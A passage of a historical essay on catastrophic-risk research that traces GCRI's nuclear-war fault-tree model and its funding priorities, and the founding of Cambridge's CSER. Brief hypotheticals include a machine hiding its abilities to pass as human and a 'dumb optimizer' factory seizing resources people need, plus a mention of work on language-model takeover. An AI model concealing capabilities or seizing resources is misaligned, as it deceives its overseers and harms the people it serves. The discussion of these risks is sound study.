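If the missiles came from another continent, the president might have up to half an hour to decide, but almost no time if they came from a submarine near the coast. In the model, a first-stage alarm that officers fail to explain in time can also go all the way to the president during a crisis, because leaders who already expect an attack may act on weaker evidence.

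Barrett and colleagues drew these steps as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a disaster. In simplified form, their calculation is:

**rate of inadvertent war = the sum, over all kinds of false alarm, of alarms per year × the chance that every safeguard fails**

For example, the available American records average about 0.86 second-stage alarms a year, or about 1.7 for two countries with the same rate. Suppose one in 50 of these reaches a president as an apparent attack, and a president who receives such a warning launches one time in four. The launch rate would then be 1.7 × 0.02 × 0.25, or a little under 1% a year. The 0.02 and 0.25 are invented, and their real values are the hardest part of the model to find.

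The main inputs were:

| Input | Value in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Second-stage alarms in each country | None or two a year | The same years |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
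| Chance of a nuclear terrorist attack | A wide range | A survey of security experts |

No leader had ever launched missiles because of a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which an alarm had led a leader to consider it, when Russia mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile in 1995. To estimate probabilities for events that had never happened, they started by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then adjusted for the cases in which the event could have happened but did not. With only one such case, their method puts the chance that a leader who considers launching will do so at one in three on average, with a wide 90% range from about 3% to 78%.

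The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing different values for the inputs each time. They did this under two assumptions about calm periods. In one version leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and in the other they would believe it only during a crisis. These were the results for the chance of an inadvertent war in a given year:

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
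|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the first version, the 90% range runs from one war in 5,000 years to one in 14 years, a 350-fold difference. In the second, the top of the range is 5,000 times the bottom.

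The historical record did little to narrow the range. The warning systems had been in place for about 37 years without an inadvertent war. If the risk were 8% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would be about 5%, so the record is evidence against risks above 8% a year, but it hardly helps to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. The researchers also noted that their alarm counts were three decades old and that some of their inputs were probably too high. But the model omitted many possible failures. They advised readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to particular numbers.

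John Hallam, an Australian campaigner for nuclear disarmament, thought the work was very important but objected to its division of time into crisis and calm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and Colonel Stanislav Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false. Hallam told Scientific American that the false alarm did not happen during a formally defined crisis, but that both sides were tense and ready to fire.

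Baum found the results hard to communicate. In *New Paper*, his announcement of the article, he wrote that quoting only part of them could give readers a false sense of precision. He later gave wrong figures for his model in a talk at a Vienna conference in December 2014, and posted a correction in February 2015.

### What the model implied about AI

Barrett and colleagues hoped that estimating the annual probability of nuclear war would make it easier to compare with other catastrophic risks, such as asteroids and pandemics. But Baum told GiveWell in October 2013 that the wide range of their estimate showed the limits of even a detailed study.

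His point was about catastrophic risks in general, but the risk from AI was harder to estimate than the risk of nuclear war. The nuclear model could use counts of past false alarms, a known chain of decisions and decades of experience with the weapons. Nobody had operated an AI capable of taking over the world, so there were no failure rates to put into a fault tree. If a careful study of nuclear war left a 350-fold range, the 2008 Oxford conference's median estimate of a 5% risk of extinction from AI deserved little confidence.

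That doesn't mean AI was the smaller danger. In the first version of the model, the 90% range for the chance of nuclear war over a century, assuming constant risk, runs from about 2% to near certainty. If one in ten such wars would permanently end civilization, the chance of a permanent loss from nuclear war is between 0.2% and 10%. A 5% estimate for AI falls inside that range, so it's unclear which danger was greater. If only one war in a hundred would be permanent, the range is 0.02% to 1%, and AI is the greater danger at 5%. But if the real risk from AI were 0.5%, it would fall inside even this lower range, and the order would again be unclear.

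Someone confident that survivors would rebuild after a nuclear war could therefore put AI first, even though the chance of war was uncertain. But they would have to trust an estimate for AI that had much less evidence behind it.

Baum had other doubts about probability estimates. He said the surveys of catastrophic risk by Martin Rees, Nick Bostrom and Richard Posner lacked careful probabilistic analysis. Rees's estimate that humanity had a 50% chance of surviving the next century depended on many details that nobody understood well. An estimate can also change the risk itself, because people frightened by it may act to reduce the danger. Baum thought asteroids were one of the few risks scientists could estimate with confidence, and that risk was low.

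### AI as one subject among several

Baum had studied expert opinion on AI before GCRI existed. In March 2009, he, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and 17 said they were actively doing AI research. The questionnaire drew on one that other researchers had used to ask climate scientists about the effects of airborne particles.

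Survey respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing as human in conversation (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third grader, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpassing human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-level science might be easier than the Turing test, because a very intelligent machine would have to hide its abilities to seem human.

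Most respondents expected little benefit from an extra $100 billion a year in research funding. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought that so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues thought these answers were sincere because the respondents would have received the money.

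The researchers also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. The answers varied widely, though four people put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Some feared the AI itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

The sample was too small and unusual to represent AI researchers. AI Impacts noted that people who attend a conference on general intelligence are probably unusually optimistic about how soon it will arrive. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, by contrast, 41% said computers would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Baum and colleagues concluded in their 2011 article that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term,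 but they did not say that AI should come before other risks.

GCRI took much the same position in its first years. On July 25, 2013, it hosted an online lecture by Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University, who used artificial general intelligence as his example of how people debate catastrophic risks. He treated the argument over AI as a subject for social science. GCRI's news summary that month also covered a program that had matched an average four-year-old on parts of an intelligence test, and cited an article in which Brundage explained that computers could be expected to do well on those parts.

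In October 2013, Baum suggested to GiveWell that DARPA might adopt AI safety, but he warned that the Department of Defense could find the risk too speculative. He also saw value in having a "champion" inside a department, a role one of his colleagues had played for catastrophic risks at the Department of Homeland Security before retiring.

Baum knew the case for putting AI first. He was the MIRI adviser who reviewed James Barrat's book in November 2013. He also accepted the moral premise of the permanence argument. In 2015 he said that everything valuable in itself should count equally whenever it exists, and that GCRI focused on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm. He therefore disagreed with the people who put AI first more about evidence and strategy than about how much the future matters.

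### Ranking actions instead of risks

Baum explained his position most directly on March 3, 2015, when he answered questions on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. When someone asked which risks concerned him most, he said he avoided ranking them.

One reason was that the risks affect one another. He cited the geoengineering scenario and a recent conversation with the physicist Max Tegmark about how AI in nuclear command systems could change the risk of nuclear war. A war that started this way would belong under both AI and nuclear risk, so the size of the "AI risk" would depend partly on how someone counted it.

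A second reason was that people have to choose actions, and they may have a better opportunity to reduce a smaller risk. Baum suggested that some astronomers should perhaps work on asteroids, even though an impact is unlikely. Suppose the risk of extinction is 0.001% from asteroids and 5% from AI, and a group of astronomers could remove 10% of the asteroid risk or, after retraining, 0.001% of the AI risk. Working on asteroids would lower the total risk by 0.0001 percentage points, twice as much as working on AI, although the risk from AI is 5,000 times as large.

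Baum also thought the answer depended on the period. He said nuclear war and pandemics were probably the biggest risks over the next 12 months. Over the next 50 to 100 years, people would have to worry about these as well as a mix of environmental and technological risks. He did not single out AI. When another questioner suggested that totalitarianism was at least as likely as an AI catastrophe, he replied that he had no confident estimates of their relative probabilities.

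These answers came two years after GCRI set its early agenda, but parts of the reasoning were older. The geoengineering paper, from early 2013, was about links between risks. In October 2013 he told GiveWell that different catastrophes had different timelines. In the Scientific American profile, published in early 2014, he said the central question in his work was how to reduce global catastrophe most effectively. No explicit refusal to rank risks is documented before 2015.

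The point about actions is sound, but it weakens the case for AI less than it might seem. Someone who thinks the next dollar should go to AI safety is already ranking actions, and can agree that astronomers should look for asteroids. A donor with no special skills who is choosing between a nuclear program and an AI program still has to estimate roughly how much risk each would remove, and Baum distrusted such estimates.

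The approach works well for comparing ways to reduce a single risk. In the nuclear model, moving both countries' submarines away from each other's coasts lowered the median risk by two-thirds in one version and nine-tenths in the other. An official could use that result to choose between nuclear policies without knowing whether the risk was 0.02% or 7% a year, but could not use it to decide whether to fund submarine talks or AI research.

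### The integrated assessment

GCRI tried to make these comparisons itself. In February 2015 it changed its mission from mobilizing the world's experts to developing the best ways to confront humanity's gravest threats. In *February Newsletter*, Baum (2015) announced that GCRI would concentrate on its own research and that its main project would be an "integrated assessment", a single study of all the catastrophic risks and the best ways to reduce them. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes integrated assessments as combining several lines of research, usually to solve a practical problem.

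The change partly corrected an earlier mistake. In the March 2015 question session, Baum said GCRI's biggest mistake had been getting caught up in an "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects" instead of setting priorities. GCRI existed to work out which efforts mattered most, but it had not done this for its own work. The range of its early publications is therefore weak evidence that Baum and Barrett had weighed AI against other risks and decided how much time it deserved.

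Baum hoped to raise up to about $1 million a year for the assessment. But most institutional funders had programs on only one risk at a time, so GCRI had to piece the work together from other projects. His curriculum vitae lists selected major grants to GCRI, which add up as follows by the year they began:

| Years | For AI | For other named subjects | No subject named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | $0 | $96,658 | $8,400 |
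| 2015–2017 | $115,000 | $155,000 | $0 |
| 2018–2022 | $960,000 | $0 | $422,000 |
| 2023–May 2025 | $0 | $0 | $53,000 |

The total is about $1.8 million, less than two years of the budget Baum had hoped for. At least $1,075,000 of it, or 59%, was for AI. Most of the money with no stated subject came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, who gave some of it jointly with another donor.

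### How AI became the largest subject

The first AI grant in the table, from 2015, paid Baum and Barrett $100,000 to evaluate safe ways of developing superintelligence. It came from the Future of Life Institute program that Elon Musk financed, with support from Open Philanthropy. During this period they built a model of how a self-improving AI might cause a catastrophe. Baum was writing mostly about AI in the summer of 2016, but by the end of August he was moving back to catastrophic risks in general.

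He soon returned to AI. In 2017 he published a survey that found 45 projects in 30 countries trying to build artificial general intelligence. The Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation then became the main funder of GCRI's AI work, making grants of $200,000 or $250,000 in most years from 2018 to 2022.

In its plans for 2019, GCRI said that AI was its largest focus "due to both funder interest and an abundance of good opportunities". It noted that governments were starting to take an interest in AI and that few people were studying its social and political side. GCRI also had a head start and could apply lessons from climate change and other risks. These reasons combine a version of the neglect argument with the kind of reasons Baum had given in 2015, about where an organization can do useful work. GCRI did not say that it now considered AI the greatest danger.

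It still called the comparison of risks the "conceptual heart" of the institute, but said this work had never received significant funding. Funders had shown remarkably little interest in learning which risks mattered most. GCRI preferred not to rank risks, but it ended up following its funders' rankings because most funders had chosen a risk before they approached it.

Some questions still required comparing risks. GCRI gave the example of nuclear power, which could reduce climate change but make nuclear war more likely. Knowing whether it reduces the total risk requires estimating both effects. Yet by then GCRI was unsure how much risk analysis was worth doing. Its interviews with AI experts had taken a lot of time, and it was considering simpler methods.

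The plans also described how debate about the dangers of advanced nanotechnology had almost disappeared by 2019, although the technology had kept advancing. Ten or twenty years earlier the debate had been intense, and Bostrom had put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his 2002 list of possible causes of extinction. Baum guessed that the reasons for the decline were mainly social, as people interested in catastrophic risks had moved on to other technologies, especially AI. So few specialists remained that a journal published a paper he had co-written on the subject with one peer reviewer instead of the usual two or three. If he was right, the attention a risk receives is poor evidence of its size, including in the case of AI.

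### GCRI in 2025 and 2026

GCRI's core team peaked at five people in 2021–2022. Barrett moved to the Department of Homeland Security in late 2024 but remained an adviser, leaving Baum as the team's only member. GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) says that the institute had considered closing. Baum blamed a "siloed environment" that favored work on specific risks, but took full responsibility for the institute's size and said it could have done many things differently. He decided to continue because he still saw a need for an independent institute that worked across the risks, and warned that people who work on only one risk may reduce it while increasing another.

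AI was one of several subjects in the program that followed. In 2024 Baum had published a framework for judging whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could take over the world, and found that the models of the time fell short on all seven criteria. On his website, Baum (2026) still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, but with "some worrying uncertainty".

Much of his other work in 2025 and 2026 was about democracy. He wrote that experts like him had weakened it by advising officials directly and leaving out ordinary citizens. In 2013 he had proposed reducing the risk from AI by persuading a military research agency. By July 2026 he favored organizing citizens to demand better policies. He cited public opposition to data centers, which he said was already changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models.

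GCRI also published a collection of articles on world peace in March 2026, along with commentaries on the wars in Ukraine and Iran. In August, Baum and four co-authors published a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risks, including through their research on new technologies, their environmental damage and their work after disasters.

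## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

Like GCRI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew out of a conversation, this one about AI, in a Copenhagen taxi in the summer of 2011. Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, asked Jaan Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer, and said he spent much of his time trying to improve those odds.

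Price told the story in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), an essay for the *New York Times*. He already knew about the intelligence explosion hypothesis, but he had never met anyone who found it as pressing as Tallinn did, let alone someone with a solid career in software. Tallinn's commitment to doing something about it also impressed him.

Taken literally, Tallinn's estimate was very high. Heart disease and cancer each caused a little under a quarter of American deaths in 2011, so an equal chance of dying through AI would be about one in five. Tallinn was 39, so the estimate covered perhaps the next fifty years. By comparison, the median answer at the 2008 Oxford conference was a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. But Tallinn may not have meant his estimate so exactly. Price added that Tallinn was not always that pessimistic, and said in the University of Cambridge article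 that publicized the centre that the estimate came from Tallinn's "pessimistic moments".

Price already knew the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees, who had been warning for years that people might destroy themselves with their own technology. Rees wrote mostly about biotechnology. Price thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles, so he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, where Rees was master. The three were soon planning a research centre.

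The founders came together because of AI but disagreed on how high to rank it. A commenter on *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), an online forum thread, wrote that Tallinn and Price were very concerned about AI, while Rees worried most about biological risks. The comment is second-hand, but it fits what Price and Rees said themselves.

### Price's three propositions

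Price summed up his case for worrying about AI in three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are largely accidents of biology.
2. That intelligence is still essential to people, because it makes them who they are and accounts for their success.
3. Technology is likely to give people a way around the biological limits, either by altering their own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

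To support the first, he listed limits on how the brain evolved, most of which machines would not face. The brain had to fit through a birth canal, survive in an animal that moved around a dangerous world, and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. It also had to evolve by mutation and selection from whatever existed tens of millions of years ago.

For the second, he compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji. In his analogy, people have lived on the mountain for hundreds of generations. Its height lets them dominate other species, and its shape is part of their sense of what they are. It has hardly changed in many thousands of years.

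If the third proposition is true, people may soon be able to reshape the mountain or build higher ones. Price thought this would end "business as usual", because the most important constant in human life would start to change. He was unsure who "we" would be afterwards. People might live among superior machines, extend their own minds, or become something no longer human.

The propositions give good reason to expect a very large change, but they do not show that the change would be bad. Price also saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through it in reasonable shape, and he thought that was cause for concern. As an example of harm without malice, he said in the university's article that gorillas are dying out because people control the environment in ways that suit people.

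This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to ignore the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price again defended the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a city is willing to ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 100 people. If it judges risks by expected deaths, it can ignore an accident that would kill seven billion people only if the chance is below 1 in 70 billion.

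Almost anyone who takes AI risk at all seriously will put it above that line, along with asteroids and nearly every other danger that scientists have worried about. The principle is useful for deciding which dangers deserve some study, but not for choosing which to study first.

### The objections he answered

Price considered three objections to the idea that machines would match human intelligence: that AI had a poor record, that minds might differ fundamentally from computers, and that nobody could say clearly what intelligence was.

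Price answered the third objection by asking what intelligence does. People control their environment much better than other species do, so the question is whether machines could do better still. That concern doesn't require a definition of intelligence. He also pointed out that machines already drove cars, in response to the possible objection that they cannot really "control" anything.

Price took a similar approach to the difference between minds and computers. Even if no computer ever writes philosophy or appreciates the sublime, he asked, why would a machine need those abilities to control the Earth more effectively than people do? The main threat might come from machines with simple goals, which people in the field called "dumb optimizers". An automated furniture factory, for example, might take over resources that people need to survive because doing so would let it make far more furniture.

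This is a good reply to people who think machines will lack feeling or insight, but a weaker one to people who think machines will never be able to plan in an unfamiliar world, since a machine without that ability could not take over anything. Price had two more arguments for the second group.

Price called the first "the blow to the head". He argued that biology produced human intelligence with the material inside the skull, where scientists can study it. Once they understand how it works, they will know, at least in principle, how to produce intelligence artificially. He admitted that this might fail, because biology might already have reached some kind of maximum or the brain might be too hard to understand for the foreseeable future. But he asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on either possibility.

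In the second, "the blow from below", Price asked doubters how far up the mountain AI could get, and whether a machine could do what a fish or an early mammal does. Wherever they drew the line, they would have to name the next thing biology did that no machine could possibly do, and he had no idea what that could be.

Both arguments work well against the claim that machine intelligence is impossible. But people who pointed to AI's poor record were often arguing about how long it would take, and they could accept everything Price said about fish and still expect it to take 500 years. Price's own forecast in the university's article was only that the shift might come "this century or next".

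In the same article, he and Tallinn argued from the growth of computing power. The brain shows that a certain amount of complexity is enough for intelligence, and chip power was doubling every two years, or growing about a thousandfold every twenty. They thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach the level of the brain. However, a faster computer still needs the right program, and nobody could say when someone would write it.

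AI's record soon improved. In 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, playing moves that no person would have chosen. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, discussed the program in a 2017 interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

### What did and did not persuade Price

Price accepted Tallinn's concern because he saw no good reason to feel safe, but he did not accept Tallinn's estimate. He wrote that he claimed no great expertise and had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi.

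That is a much weaker claim than Tallinn's. One person might put the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 20%, and both could say they had no grounds for confidence. This twentyfold difference may not matter much when deciding whether to found a research centre, but it could change a funder's decision about whether to support AI safety before pandemic research.

Tallinn compared the centre's work to wearing a seat belt, which most people think makes sense even though an accident is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes things worse. Price added that many people still don't wear one in taxis, perhaps because they are optimists or don't want to offend the driver.

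Seat belts are cheap, so the comparison works best as an argument for spending a little, which is all the founders asked for. In their first statement, which KurzweilAI quoted in June 2012, they spoke of steering "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards the problem. The comparison does not favor AI over other dangers, since it also supports research on engineered viruses.

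Price had by then met many scholars who thought these dangers were important and badly understudied, but they disagreed about which were most pressing. A Cambridge zoologist told him that he worried most about deadly designer bacteria, which someone might release by accident or on purpose once making them became almost as easy as using an app. AI risk seemed comparatively far-fetched to the zoologist, who admitted that he was no expert on AI and added that in many fields even experts do little better than chance.

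If he was right about experts, his own ranking was no more reliable than Tallinn's. One sensible response to such disagreement is to study several dangers and postpone ranking them. Price did not say this in his essay, but the centre he and his colleagues set up took this approach.

### Rees on biotechnology and AI

In his 2003 book, *Our Final Century*, Rees had discussed AI, biological weapons, nanotechnology and experiments in high-energy physics, and concluded that civilization had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres think that estimate has little scientific value, but they credit the book with drawing attention to the subject. They place Rees in a tradition of concerned scientists that goes back to the physicists who warned about nuclear weapons after 1945. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, after whom Price's professorship is named, wrote one of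 the best-known warnings with Albert Einstein and others.

Rees worried about biotechnology mainly because a few people could do enormous damage with it. He liked to say that in a global village, the village idiot can have global reach. He was known for offering to bet that a biological disaster would kill about a million people within a few years.

Rees was much less sure about AI. In an interview with the radio host Brooke Gladstone for WNYC Studios soon after the launch, he listed nuclear war, bioterrorism, pandemics, cyberterrorism and climate change, then said that "perhaps" computer networks would develop a mind of their own, which might or might not be science fiction. When Gladstone asked which existential risk he thought least probable, he said he hoped a runaway computer catastrophe had no probability, "but I don't know".

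He still wanted researchers to look into it. In the same interview he compared the centre's work to insuring a house that one does not expect to burn down. He also warned that the risks journalists liked best might be the least probable, and said academics should work out which ones deserved attention.

His later statements were similar. In a March 2013 editorial for *Science*, which the centre published in part as *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013), he wrote that some of the scenarios might be science fiction but others might be "disquietingly real". In January 2014, answering a question about unfamiliar dangers in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world* (Rees, 2014), he began with climate change and failures of communications networks, then "more speculatively" mentioned people making lethal viruses in home laboratories and AI smarter than humans. That November, the abstract of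 his Harvard lecture *Catastrophic Risks* (Rees, 2014) listed advanced AI, biotechnology and geoengineering as less well-studied sources of danger. He may have become more worried about AI during the year, but a list in an abstract is weak evidence of that.

Rees told the 2014 interviewer that the centre would bring scientists together to create a register of new risks and separate the ones worth thinking about from the ones that could safely be left to science fiction. As an example of how such a register might help, he said that before September 11, 2001, hardly anyone had thought about terrorists flying planes into buildings, so nobody recognized the warning when a student behaved suspiciously at a flying school.

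A register like this would have to include a judgment about AI. Tallinn already thought the danger was serious enough to work on, while Rees saw how serious it was as one of the questions the centre should answer.

### Only dangers of our own making

The founders needed a subject broad enough for all three of them. Price wrote that they used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to the human species that were "our fault" because they came from human technology. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which covers asteroids as well as AI. Price agreed that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could wipe people out, but he thought natural risks were comparatively well studied and probably comparatively minor.

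The table applies the criterion to nine dangers. The middle column gives a judgment about each danger's cause, and the last column shows whether the founders named the danger in their first statement.

| Danger | Does it come from human technology? | Named in June 2012? |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered organisms | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Yes |
| Human-caused climate change | Yes, as a side effect of burning fuel | Yes |
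| Nuclear war | Yes | No |
| Natural pandemics | Partly: air travel spreads them | No |
| Loss of species | Partly: hunting and land clearance also cause it | No |
| Asteroid impacts | No | No |
| Volcanic eruptions | No | No |

A good argument supports Price's claim that natural risks are minor. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the real risk is probably lower. The argument is not conclusive, because only a species that survived could make the calculation. But humans have no comparable record of surviving engineered viruses or advanced AI, so nobody can make even this rough estimate for them. Rees made the same point about natural risks informally when he told Gladstone that asteroid impacts were no more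 likely now than they had been for the Neanderthals.

Neither the June statement nor the university's November article included nuclear war, although it clearly comes from human technology and Rees put it first when he listed the dangers on the radio. Perhaps the founders thought that other people already studied it well enough, which was part of Price's reason for leaving out asteroids. Some journalists added it anyway. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* listed the centre's "four greatest threats" as AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology.

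The criterion also separates dangers that people might want to study together. Rees stressed that the modern world is more vulnerable because it depends on global food and computer networks. This dependence would worsen the effects of both a volcanic eruption that ruined harvests and a cyberattack on shipping, so human technology can make a natural disaster worse without causing it.

For AI, the most important feature of the criterion is that it does not require a ranking. To get AI onto the centre's list, someone only had to show that it would come from human technology and could be catastrophic, not that it was the greatest danger or even a probable one. This made it easy for Rees and the zoologist to work with Tallinn, but it did not settle how much of the centre's time AI should get.

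### The centre up to the end of 2013

For its first year and a half, CSER had only a plan, some advisers and three founders with other jobs. The eight advisers listed in June 2012 included the philosophers Nick Bostrom, David Chalmers and Tim Crane. The others were the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and David Cleevely, who had founded Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Bostrom was studying the dangers of AI, but none of the eight was an AI researcher by profession. The physicist Stephen Hawking had joined by the summer of 2013.

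The list of advisers suited a centre that studied many subjects, but it was less useful for settling whether AI was dangerous, because it included no one who built AI systems and could tell the founders where the arguments were weak.

The university publicized the plan in November 2012. Its article said the centre would cover subjects from biotechnology and nanotechnology to climate change "and even artificial intelligence", but gave most of its space to AI. Newspapers also focused on AI. One reader of the online forum checked 16 news stories and found that eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned the films in the text.

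The publicity made the centre famous before it had employed anyone, and linked it to killer robots. This was a problem for Price, who wanted to make the subject respectable. He had told the university that if these risks were real, keeping them outside "serious" investigation for sociological reasons was an additional danger. He hoped Cambridge's reputation would help. Rees told Gladstone that the response to one big newspaper article had been surprisingly positive.

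In 2013 the founders began turning the plan into an institution. The university's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host them. They shared a manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh, with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Tallinn's seed money also paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and grant applications. MIRI, which worked only on AI, helped too. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked its director, Luke Muehlhauser, for advice and for offering some of MIRI's volunteers.

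The founders' main hope for research money was the European Research Council. In January 2013 they and the Oxford institute applied for a grant to create "A New Science of Existential Risk" through a five-year program. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, an expert on sustainability and obligations to future generations, joined Price, Rees and Bostrom on the application. Reviewers ranked it very highly, and it passed the first two rounds but failed at a late stage. Ó hÉigeartaigh said it had always been a long shot, because they were asking for a lot of money for something that was not a traditional academic discipline. That fall, an application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council failed in the same way.

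The centre had no research team at the end of 2013, so there is no research from this period to show how it divided its time. The founders' statements, their advisers and the subject of their largest application all suggest that the centre was meant to study many risks.

Tallinn was the founder most worried about AI, and his money kept the centre going, yet he helped set it up with a much wider remit. He was also funding MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, so he did not have to choose between supporting AI work and supporting a broader centre. A donor who puts AI first can still fund a broad institute, particularly if it makes a neglected subject more respectable. When a reader asked why the founders did not pay for everything themselves, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that outside funding, especially from academic bodies, would probably make an organization look more reputable.

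### A separate centre for AI

The founders kept to their theme in a public lecture in Cambridge in February 2014. In the abstract of *Existential Risk*, Price, Rees and Tallinn (2014) warned, without singling out AI, that the greatest threats to human survival in the coming century might come from technology, and promised enormous benefits if people avoided the pitfalls.

The centre won its first large grants in 2015 and grew from one researcher to eight between that September and August 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh described their work in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). Yang Liu studied how advanced AI systems should make decisions, and Catherine Rhodes studied biological risks and the governance of biotechnology. Others worked on disaster law, the ethics of population, ways of spotting new risks early, and how scientists think about extreme risks. A specialist in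 environmental risks was due to arrive in September 2016.

Ó hÉigeartaigh listed ten research areas as current priorities, two of them specifically about AI. Four of the six additional priorities for the coming year involved AI: technical safety research, policy, autonomous weapons and, possibly, cybersecurity. AI was clearly becoming more important to the centre, though it planned to do much of the new work with other groups.

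One of these groups was a new centre that had grown out of CSER. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave Cambridge £10 million for a centre on the future of AI. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), people at CSER and CRASSH had developed the proposal, but the new centre would be independent. It opened in October 2016 in collaboration with Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Hawking, quoted by the University of Cambridge (2016), said that powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which.

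Ó hÉigeartaigh called the Leverhulme centre a "major side project" that CSER had spun off. Its first recruitment drive was for five researchers in Cambridge, a large number for a side project, since CSER itself had only eight. The same people helped run both centres. Price became the Leverhulme centre's academic director, and Rees was affiliated with it, as The Long and Short's *We need the best of human intelligence* noted.

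The split gave AI far more money and staff without making CSER an AI institute, but it was not quite a decision to put AI first among catastrophic risks. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced that the new centre would explore the opportunities of AI as well as its challenges. A researcher there might study whether a program that recommends bank loans discriminates against poor applicants, an important question that has little to do with human extinction. So some of the £10 million went to problems that none of the founders would have called existential.

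The founders' different worries were still visible in 2017. In his interview for the Templeton foundation, which was funding five CSER researchers, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Rees was particularly worried about the risk of powerful biological weapons, while Price, Tallinn and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had become an adviser, were concerned about AI systems that people could not control.

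When asked whether these risks kept him awake, Ó hÉigeartaigh said they did, and talked about nuclear war, climate change and species loss before biotechnology and AI. He called AI "something of an x factor". He said the systems of 2017 were not capable enough to cause a global catastrophe, but things could be very different in 20 to 50 years. He also expected AI to help with other dangers, for example by analyzing enormous amounts of climate data.

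### The centre in 2026

CSER is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* divides the work between them as follows:

| Centre | Main subject |
|---|---|
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilization, and methods for identifying and assessing them |
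| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Making AI broadly beneficial, including its effects on democracy, discrimination, war and the environment |
| Centre for Human-Inspired AI | Combining human and machine intelligence |

Two of the three centres work on AI, so it has become the institute's largest single subject. CSER covers AI as one of several extreme risks. CSER's two current projects are Managing Extreme Technological Risk and Extreme Risks and the Global Environment, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. CSER's staff include Charlotte Hammer, who works on health security, and the volcanologist Lara Mani.

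A volcanologist would have been an odd appointment under the founders' original criterion. The institute's page now describes CSER's subject as extreme risks associated with "emerging technologies and human activity", which is broader than technology alone but still doesn't obviously include volcanoes. Beard, who works at CSER, and Torres describe a shift in the field from sorting risks by their main cause, as the founders did, to studying society's vulnerabilities. Under that approach, it matters less whether people caused a catastrophe.

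People worried about AI have continued to fund the broader centre. The Future of Life Institute, which had distributed Elon Musk's grants for AI safety in 2015, recommended a $1 million grant to CSER. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, its support paid for a five-year director position, and the historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023.

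## The Skoll Global Threats Fund

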